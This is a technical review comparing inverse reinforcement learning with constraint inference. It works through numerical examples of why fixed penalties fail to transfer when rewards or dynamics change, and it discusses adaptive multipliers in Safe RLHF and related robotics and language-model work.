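where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic terms. The second bound has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 11 at the 0.7 they use in their grid experiments. The term $\sigma$ can widen the gap, because it grows with $R_{\max}$ divided by the smallest nonzero difference in long-run reward between an action and the expert's policy. If rewards go up to 1 and that difference is 0.1, this ratio contributes a factor of about 1,500 to $\sigma^2$.

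A constraint learner has to make a sharper distinction than a learner that only corrects the reward. Suppose an action the expert never takes would earn her 0.01 more than her own policy. A reward correction of just over 0.01 explains why she avoids it. If the action would earn 0.01 less, no correction is needed. A small error in estimating the action's value therefore changes the correction only slightly, but it can switch the cost function between forbidding the action and allowing it.

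Both results are upper bounds, so a larger bound for constraint inference doesn't prove that it needs more data. The two accuracies also have different units, since one measures errors in rewards and the other measures errors in costs whose scale is partly arbitrary. In the experiments, though, the correction converged faster in the environment where it was learned.

### A correction that becomes too small

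Yue and colleagues give an example on a grid with two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom of the left column and gets a reward of 10 for reaching the top of it. The middle cell of that column is forbidden, and the discount factor is 0.7. From the cell just below the forbidden one, going straight up is worth 4.9 and going around through the right column is worth 2.4. A correction of $-3$ on the forbidden cell lowers the first value to 1.9, so the agent goes around, as the expert does.

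In the new environment, the reward at the top is 20, and in four of the cells the agent moves at random 30% of the time. With the same correction, going up is worth 6.8 and going around is worth 4.0, so the agent walks through the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward alone would cause the same failure, because going around would be worth 4.8, which is still less than 6.8. Watching experts under several dynamics, as Villin and colleagues do to learn transferable rewards, wouldn't protect against this kind of failure.

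Their Theorem 5.3 gives the general condition. In the original environment, the correction makes the forbidden action worse than the expert's by some margin (0.5 in the example). The correction fails if the new reward, the new dynamics and the resulting change in the expert's policy together raise the relative value of the forbidden action by more than that margin and make it better than every other action.

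A correction of $-100$ would have explained the same demonstrations and still worked after the move. The theorem is about particular corrections, so the risk depends on which one the learner finds, and training does little to push it toward a large one. If the agent with rewards of 0 and 2 is instead banned from ever taking $a_2$, each training step raises the penalty in proportion to how often the learner still takes $a_2$, so the penalty grows more and more slowly. With simple gradient steps, it grows with the logarithm of training time, and training for a hundred times as long adds only about 4.6. The size of the penalty then depends mostly on when the researchers stopped training.

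### When an inferred constraint transfers

If the expert is optimal, any action that would earn more than the expert's policy must break the constraint. For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues' Lemma 5.2 shows that any cost inferred in the old environment also prevents the actions that would earn more than the expert's policy in both the old and new environments. The lemma does not cover an action that was forbidden all along but would not have earned more than the expert's policy in the old environment.

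Even for actions in both sets, the proof assumes that the learned cost falls on the forbidden action itself, which the conditions on the cost don't justify. They require only that taking the action and then following the expert's policy has a higher total cost, and the extra cost could come later.

Suppose the courier's shortcut is a corridor with no side doors. A penalty for leaving at the far end would explain why she never uses it just as well as a penalty for entering. But if a new delivery ends inside the corridor, a robot that learned the penalty for leaving will go in. So the lemma also requires the observer to have put the penalty in the right place, which the observer may not be able to tell from the old demonstrations.

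Expected-cost constraints are less protected against a change of environment. Yue and colleagues give an example in which visiting a cell has a true cost of 1, but the observer has inferred 0.85. The limit is 0.8, ignoring discounting. In the old environment, the direct path always enters the cell, so both costs rule it out. In the new environment, an agent that tries to enter the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The inferred average cost is then 0.765, which is under the limit, but the true average is 0.9.

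They prove that an inferred cost stays safe for the overlapping actions if the dynamics don't change and every previously optimal policy is still optimal. This guarantee is narrow, because under those conditions the agent could keep copying the old expert. Their analysis of expected-cost constraints also assumes that the expert never randomizes, so it doesn't cover the agent who takes $a_2$ exactly three quarters of the time.

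Banning everything the expert didn't do is an easy way to ensure safety, so Theorem 5.7 gives conditions under which a transferred cost also allows good performance. It assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that every policy visits each permitted state at least a minimum share of the time. The performance loss is small if the inferred cost already works well with the new reward under the old dynamics and the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. The bound uses constants from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper, so it is as loose as the bound in that paper.

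This theorem's setup is also slightly awkward. Yue and colleagues intend it for hard constraints, but they write the agent's problem with an entropy bonus and a finite multiplier, and no finite multiplier can make an agent with an entropy bonus obey a total ban. The result fits better if we read the ban as a very low limit on how often the agent may do the banned thing.

### Experiments in changed environments

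The main experiments use four 7-by-7 grids with forbidden cells. During learning, the goal is worth 1 and a random move replaces the agent's choice 5% of the time. In the new grids, the goal is worth 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the rate of random moves is 10%. Yue and colleagues ran three seeds. In the original grids, reward correction and cost inference both ended up matching the expert, and reward correction got there sooner. In the new grids, the policies from reward correction had costs above zero. The policies from inferred costs fell to zero cost, and their rewards approached the expert's.

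A separate test on the first grid used an expected-cost constraint with a limit of 0.015 and changed only the reward at the goal.

| Reward at the goal | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Inferred constraint | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

They also tested the half-cheetah robot, using Hugessen and colleagues' code for the correction. The robot had to stay above $x=-3$. The new environment multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the robot's observations. The correction again reached zero violations first in the original environment but failed to keep the robot safe in the new one, while the inferred cost transferred better. The evidence comes from one robot and three seeds. The noise changed the robot's observations but not its mechanics,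 so this experiment tests transfer to new dynamics less directly than the grid experiments do.

### A fixed penalty or a reusable cost

The two papers agree that, on the original task, a learned correction can reproduce the expert's behavior and is simpler to train than a constraint with its own multiplier. For a new environment, Hugessen and colleagues write that the learned function should become the cost in a new constrained problem, with a new multiplier. Theorem 5.7 in the other paper also gives the transferred cost a new multiplier.

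The two groups disagree only if "inverse reinforcement learning" includes how the agent uses the result. Hugessen and colleagues ask whether the simpler method can find the cost function, while Yue and colleagues ask whether an agent can keep the old correction, at its old size, as part of a new reward. The simpler method may be able to find the cost function even though the agent can't reuse the correction in this way.

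The capped agent shows the difference. Inverse reinforcement learning gives $a_2$ a charge of 0.90, and the expert's average charge is 0.68. If $a_2$ becomes worth 5 and the charge stays the same, a new agent takes $a_2$ 98% of the time. If the agent instead has to keep its average charge at or below 0.68, it takes $a_2$ 75% of the time, which requires a multiplier of about 4.3 on the charge. The function learned in the first task can therefore be reused, but its multiplier has to be updated.

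The same is true of the test where only the goal's reward changed. All the reward in that grid is at the goal, so multiplying the correction by 1.6 when the reward rises to 1.6 would have scaled the agent's whole objective by the same factor, and its policy would have stayed safe. Few real changes are this simple. In general, the agent has to find the new multiplier by solving a constrained problem, so it has to do at deployment the search that Hugessen and colleagues removed from learning. The search is still likely to take less computation there, because the agent does it once per new task instead of once per candidate cost.

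Hugessen and colleagues go further and claim that learning the cost this way loses no transferability, because the two methods learn the same function up to a multiplier. Their theorem shows that the two problems have matching sets of solutions, but not that two training procedures will arrive at matching solutions. Solutions that fit the same expert's behavior can forbid different places.

The sign of the correction matters too. In a single choice between two paths, a bonus of 1.5 for the expert's path and a penalty of 1.5 for the other path explain her choice equally well. Yue and colleagues' definition allows either, but a bonus doesn't forbid anything, so it can't be turned into a constraint. Hugessen and colleagues' preference for nonnegative costs avoids this problem.

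Neither paper tests the claim directly. A direct test would learn a cost by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, fit a new multiplier in a new environment, and compare the result with a cost from constraint inference. *ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints on the order of events over time, runs part of this test. The researchers moved the constraints learned for each of three tasks to new, randomly generated environments (10 for one task and 4 for each of the others) and trained a new constrained policy in each. They compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' constraint learner, with a method that extracts constraints by splitting up a reward, and with two inverse reinforcement learning methods, which received extra reward features to help them.

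Such an experiment would be most informative if it changed the reward and the dynamics separately. A new multiplier can correct for a new reward, but it can't correct a cost that has the old dynamics built into it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* compares learning a tube to learning a value function rather than a reward, because tubes and value functions both already account for the system's dynamics. For example, if a cost covers the 10 meters that a car with good brakes needs to stop, multiplying it by a hundred raises the penalty in that zone but doesn't extend the zone to the 20 meters that a car with weak brakes needs.

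## What goes wrong when a prohibition is learned as a penalty

A fixed penalty can become too small or too large when only the reward changes. For the agent that may choose $a_2$ at most three quarters of the time, the cap matches a penalty of 0.90 when $a_2$ is worth 2. A new agent with that penalty instead of the cap chooses $a_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{0.90-R})$ when $a_2$ is worth $R$.

| Reward for $a_2$ | Share of $a_2$ with the cap | Share with a penalty of 0.90 | Penalty that would match the cap |
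|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | 89% | 1.90 |
| 4 | 75% | 96% | 2.90 |

At a reward of 4, the agent exceeds the cap by 21 percentage points. At a reward of 1, the cap makes no difference, because an unconstrained agent would choose $a_2$ only 73% of the time. The penalty still lowers this to 52%, which reduces the agent's score by about 7% without preventing any violations.

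Once the cap binds, the last column is $R-\ln 3$, so every extra unit of reward needs another unit of penalty to cancel it.

An observer could avoid violations by learning the penalty from the task with the highest reward. A penalty of 2.90 keeps the agent under the cap whenever the reward for $a_2$ is 4 or less. But it also lowers the share of $a_2$ to 29% when the reward is 2 and to 13% when it is 1.

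Yue and colleagues found that a penalty learned in place of a prohibition failed on a grid when only the reward for reaching the goal increased. In CoCoRL's driving tests, learned penalties also led to many more violations when the reward changed. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* suggests that the penalty was probably no longer the right size.

### Two proofs without entropy

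With an entropy bonus, the penalty was at least right for the original task. Without one, it can fail there too. Suppose the agent cares only about reward, $a_1$ is worth 0 and $a_2$ is worth 2. It chooses $a_2$ exactly three quarters of the time, as often as the cap allows. An observer who ignores the cap looks for rewards $q_1$ and $q_2$ that would explain this. An agent that chooses $a_2$ with probability $p$ would earn

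$$q_1+p\,(q_2-q_1).$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so it can reach its maximum at $p=3/4$ only if it is flat, which means $q_1=q_2$. But then $p=1$ is also optimal, and an agent that always chooses $a_2$ breaks the cap. The argument covers every reward that makes the demonstrations optimal, so no inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can avoid the problem by choosing a different one. This is CoCoRL's Proposition 1, that in some constrained problems every reward inverse reinforcement learning could return has unsafe optimal policies.

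Under the proposition, some optimal policies can still be safe. Always choosing $a_1$, for example, is also optimal under equal rewards, and it respects the cap. The paper's own example is stricter because it caps both actions at one half. The only safe policy is then to choose each action with probability one half, so a planner that never randomizes must break one of the caps.

Proposition 2 concerns a penalty shared by several tasks whose rewards the observer knows. Let $a_2$ be worth 1 in one task and 2 in another. The capped expert chooses it three quarters of the time in both. By the argument above, a penalty $w$ on $a_2$ makes this mixture optimal only if the penalized $a_2$ is worth as much as $a_1$. That requires $w=1$ in one task and $w=2$ in the other, so no single penalty works for both. (Adding a penalty to $a_1$ doesn't help, since only the difference between the two penalties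 matters.) With a penalty of 1.5, the agent would never choose $a_2$ in the task where it is worth 1 and would always choose it where it is worth 2.

An entropy bonus removes the problem in Proposition 1 but not the one in Proposition 2. With the bonus, the penalized agent has only one optimal policy, which resolves the first problem. But in the table, rewards of 2 and 4 still need different penalties (0.90 and 2.90), although using the wrong penalty causes less extreme errors.

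### Bans and very large penalties

A total ban is easier to replace with a penalty, because any penalty larger than the possible gain from breaking the ban will work. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the discounted return from the moment an agent enters a forbidden state is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, any penalty above 100 therefore stops an optimal agent from deliberately entering.

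The guarantee holds only within the assumed range of rewards. A penalty of 41 on the courier's closed cell won't stop her from cutting through when that saves 50 steps. A penalty also deters less when a path only risks entering the cell. If a path saves one step but has a one in a thousand chance of landing her there, only a penalty above 1,000 will keep her off it. An agent with an entropy bonus keeps some probability of entering the cell under any finite penalty.

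A penalty of a million would solve most of these problems for an agent that plans exactly, but it can disrupt the training of an agent that learns by trial and error. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each attempt at a task and, halfway through training, hits something on 1% of its attempts. With a penalty of 10 per collision, an attempt is worth 0.9 on average. With a penalty of 1,000, it is worth −9, so the robot does better by standing still, and then it gets no practice at avoiding collisions.

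Rare large penalties also make progress hard to measure. Estimating the robot's average score with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 attempts when the penalty is 10, but about a million when it is 1,000.

The timing of the penalty can add to the difficulty. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses a method that penalizes a run for its whole accumulated cost at the step where the run passes its limit. The reward then jumps at that boundary, and the network that predicts future rewards has to fit the jump, which grows with the penalty.

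### Fixed weights in practice

Engineers who write a constraint themselves also have to decide whether to enforce it or turn it into a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to write responses that score well under a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgments and a cost model to the harmlessness judgments. They maximized the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost, adjusting the multiplier during training.

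They compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, starting every run from Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still improved the model less than the adaptive multiplier did.

That last result is a little surprising, because if training always found the best policy, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should do just as well. Perhaps the right weight lay between the ones tested, or perhaps changing the weight during training helps training find a better policy. Repeating the training with the weight fixed at that final value would show which. The scores were also win rates judged by GPT-4 for one small model, so this evidence is early and not very precise.

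The limit in this experiment is also much weaker than a ban. Dai and colleagues first stated the requirement that every response be harmless, then relaxed it to an average because the strict version was hard to train. Their cost model gives harmless responses negative scores, so ten harmless responses at −1 can offset one harmful response at +10. After three rounds of training, which included new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.45%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that replace the average with stricter requirements. Its own method applies the trade-off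 as the model generates a response, without changing the model's weights.

Finding a good fixed weight can take several full training runs, even for one task. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the example of removing half of a network's parameters. A search over weights took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target, and a constrained method can do it in one. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried gave an average of 70%, but an adaptive multiplier did, using step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. They add that weights rarely carry over to new problems, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of everything else in the objective.

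Sometimes no penalty weight gives the same answer as the constraint. For example, the $x$ between 0° and 90° that minimizes $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below one half is 30°. If a penalty with weight $c$ replaces the limit, the quantity to minimize becomes $\cos x+c\sin x$, which is lowest at 90° when $c$ is below 1 and at 0° when $c$ is above 1, so no choice of $c$ gives 30°. An agent that can randomize can get around this by picking 0° half the time and 90° the other half, which meets the limit on average, but a single trained network usually can't be a mixture of two networks.

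Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning even though it relaxes a requirement just as much as visibly raising a limit.

### What an adaptive multiplier costs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the multiplier and the policy can keep cycling as each adjusts to the other. The multiplier also takes time to adjust. Suppose the capped agent moves to the task where $a_2$ is worth 4, and each update raises its penalty, initially 0.90, by 0.05 times the amount by which the agent exceeds the cap. Even if its policy responds instantly, the agent needs about 450 updates to come within one percentage point of the cap, and it breaks the cap throughout. So an adaptive multiplier has to adjust where violations are harmless, such as in a simulator.

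Limits that must hold in every state are even harder, because each state needs its own multiplier. Standard updates to these multipliers cause severe oscillations, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adds a quadratic penalty to reduce them.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses an adaptive multiplier to train robots that act on camera images and instructions in ordinary language. The training takes place inside a learned video simulator. On tasks with obstacles near the target, the method raised the rate of collision-free success by 8.25 percentage points over the strongest alternative. *SafeDojo* argues that a fixed penalty can still favor unsafe runs that earn a lot of reward. But none of its six baselines is the same method with a fixed weight, so the gain isn't evidence for that argument.

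SafeDojo's training algorithm compares 16 attempts at a time and divides their scores by the standard deviation. If reward and penalty were combined before this division, and one of the 16 attempts incurred a penalty of 1,000, a difference of 1 in task reward between two other attempts would shrink to about 0.004. SafeDojo avoids this by scaling rewards and costs separately before combining them.

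### A fixed weight on the excess

The case against fixed weights is weaker if the penalty applies only above the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train a language model this way. In the two-action problem, their approach would give the agent its reward and entropy bonus minus

$$w\,\max\big(p-\tfrac34,\ 0\big).$$

With $w=5$, the agent chooses $a_2$ 73% of the time at a reward of 1, so it is no longer needlessly cautious. It stops exactly at the cap for every reward from 1.1 to 6.1. Above 6.1, the temptation to exceed the cap is greater than the penalty.

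This doesn't contradict Proposition 2, because the penalty depends on how often the agent chooses $a_2$ overall, which a reward for single actions can't express. The penalty also requires a known threshold, and an observer who has learned only a fixed penalty of 0.90 per use doesn't know that threshold. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

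Pandit and colleagues prove that with a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than $\epsilon$. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that means a weight of 100. However, they allow rewards from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, and that range requires a weight twice as large. Otherwise, a response that gains $2R_{\max}$ and exceeds the limit by $1.5\epsilon$ would still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty. In practice they use a smaller weight, chosen by trying several values, so some of the tuning remains.

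Human judges compared the new model with the Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts and, counting ties as half, preferred the new one 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, the new method's own cost model rated 106 of the new model's responses safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. But the researchers had replaced the cost model as well as the multiplier. The old cost model classified only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 of them were. The better results may therefore come more from the new cost model than from the fixed weight.

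### Rules that people trade off

Some rules are meant to have exceptions. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) ask whether people always follow traffic rules or break the speed limit in an emergency. If they do break it, the limit should be modeled as a fixed penalty rather than a hard constraint.

Suppose a driver will speed only if it gains her more than 10. Speeding is worth 2 to her on an ordinary trip, so she keeps to the limit, but it is worth 500 when she is taking an injured child to the hospital, so she speeds. An observer who saw only ordinary trips and inferred a ban on speeding would build a car that kept to the limit even in that emergency.

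A cap on how often the car may speed causes a different error. Suppose the car may speed on two trips in every hundred. If only one of the hundred trips is an emergency, the car will also speed on an ordinary trip to get to work a little sooner. If five are emergencies, it won't speed on three of them. The driver's threshold of 10 doesn't depend on how many emergencies she has had.

Glazier and colleagues learn soft constraints, which they define as penalties rather than limits on an average cost. They take the task reward as known and use maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit an additional penalty to states, actions and features. On random 9-by-9 grids, the method found more of the true penalties and added fewer false ones as demonstrations increased.

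These tests provide little evidence about emergencies, however, because the simulated demonstrators could trade off their rules in principle but would hardly ever have had a reason to. A straight step carried a penalty of 4 and every violation a penalty of 50, so a deliberate violation was worthwhile only if it saved at least 13 steps, which is rarely possible on a grid that small.

Glazier and colleagues also question whether people weigh goals against rules at a fixed rate. People often favor a compromise over options that are each best in one respect. Suppose a policy based only on the goal chooses three actions with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and a policy that also accounts for the rules chooses them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two gives the middle action 1/3. The other two actions share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them is always at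 least as likely as the middle one. Glazier and colleagues therefore use a psychological model in which attention switches between the goal and the rules while a preference builds up, which can make the compromise the most likely choice. In simulation, this model produced shorter paths and fewer violations than weighted averaging. They left experiments with people for later, so they haven't shown that the model's choices resemble human ones.

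If people do choose this way, even a penalty of the right size may not transfer to a new set of routes. Under the exponential rule, adding a third route doesn't change the odds between the first two. But for someone drawn to compromises, adding a much more reckless route could make mild speeding look reasonable, even though the speed limit and the time she would save are the same.
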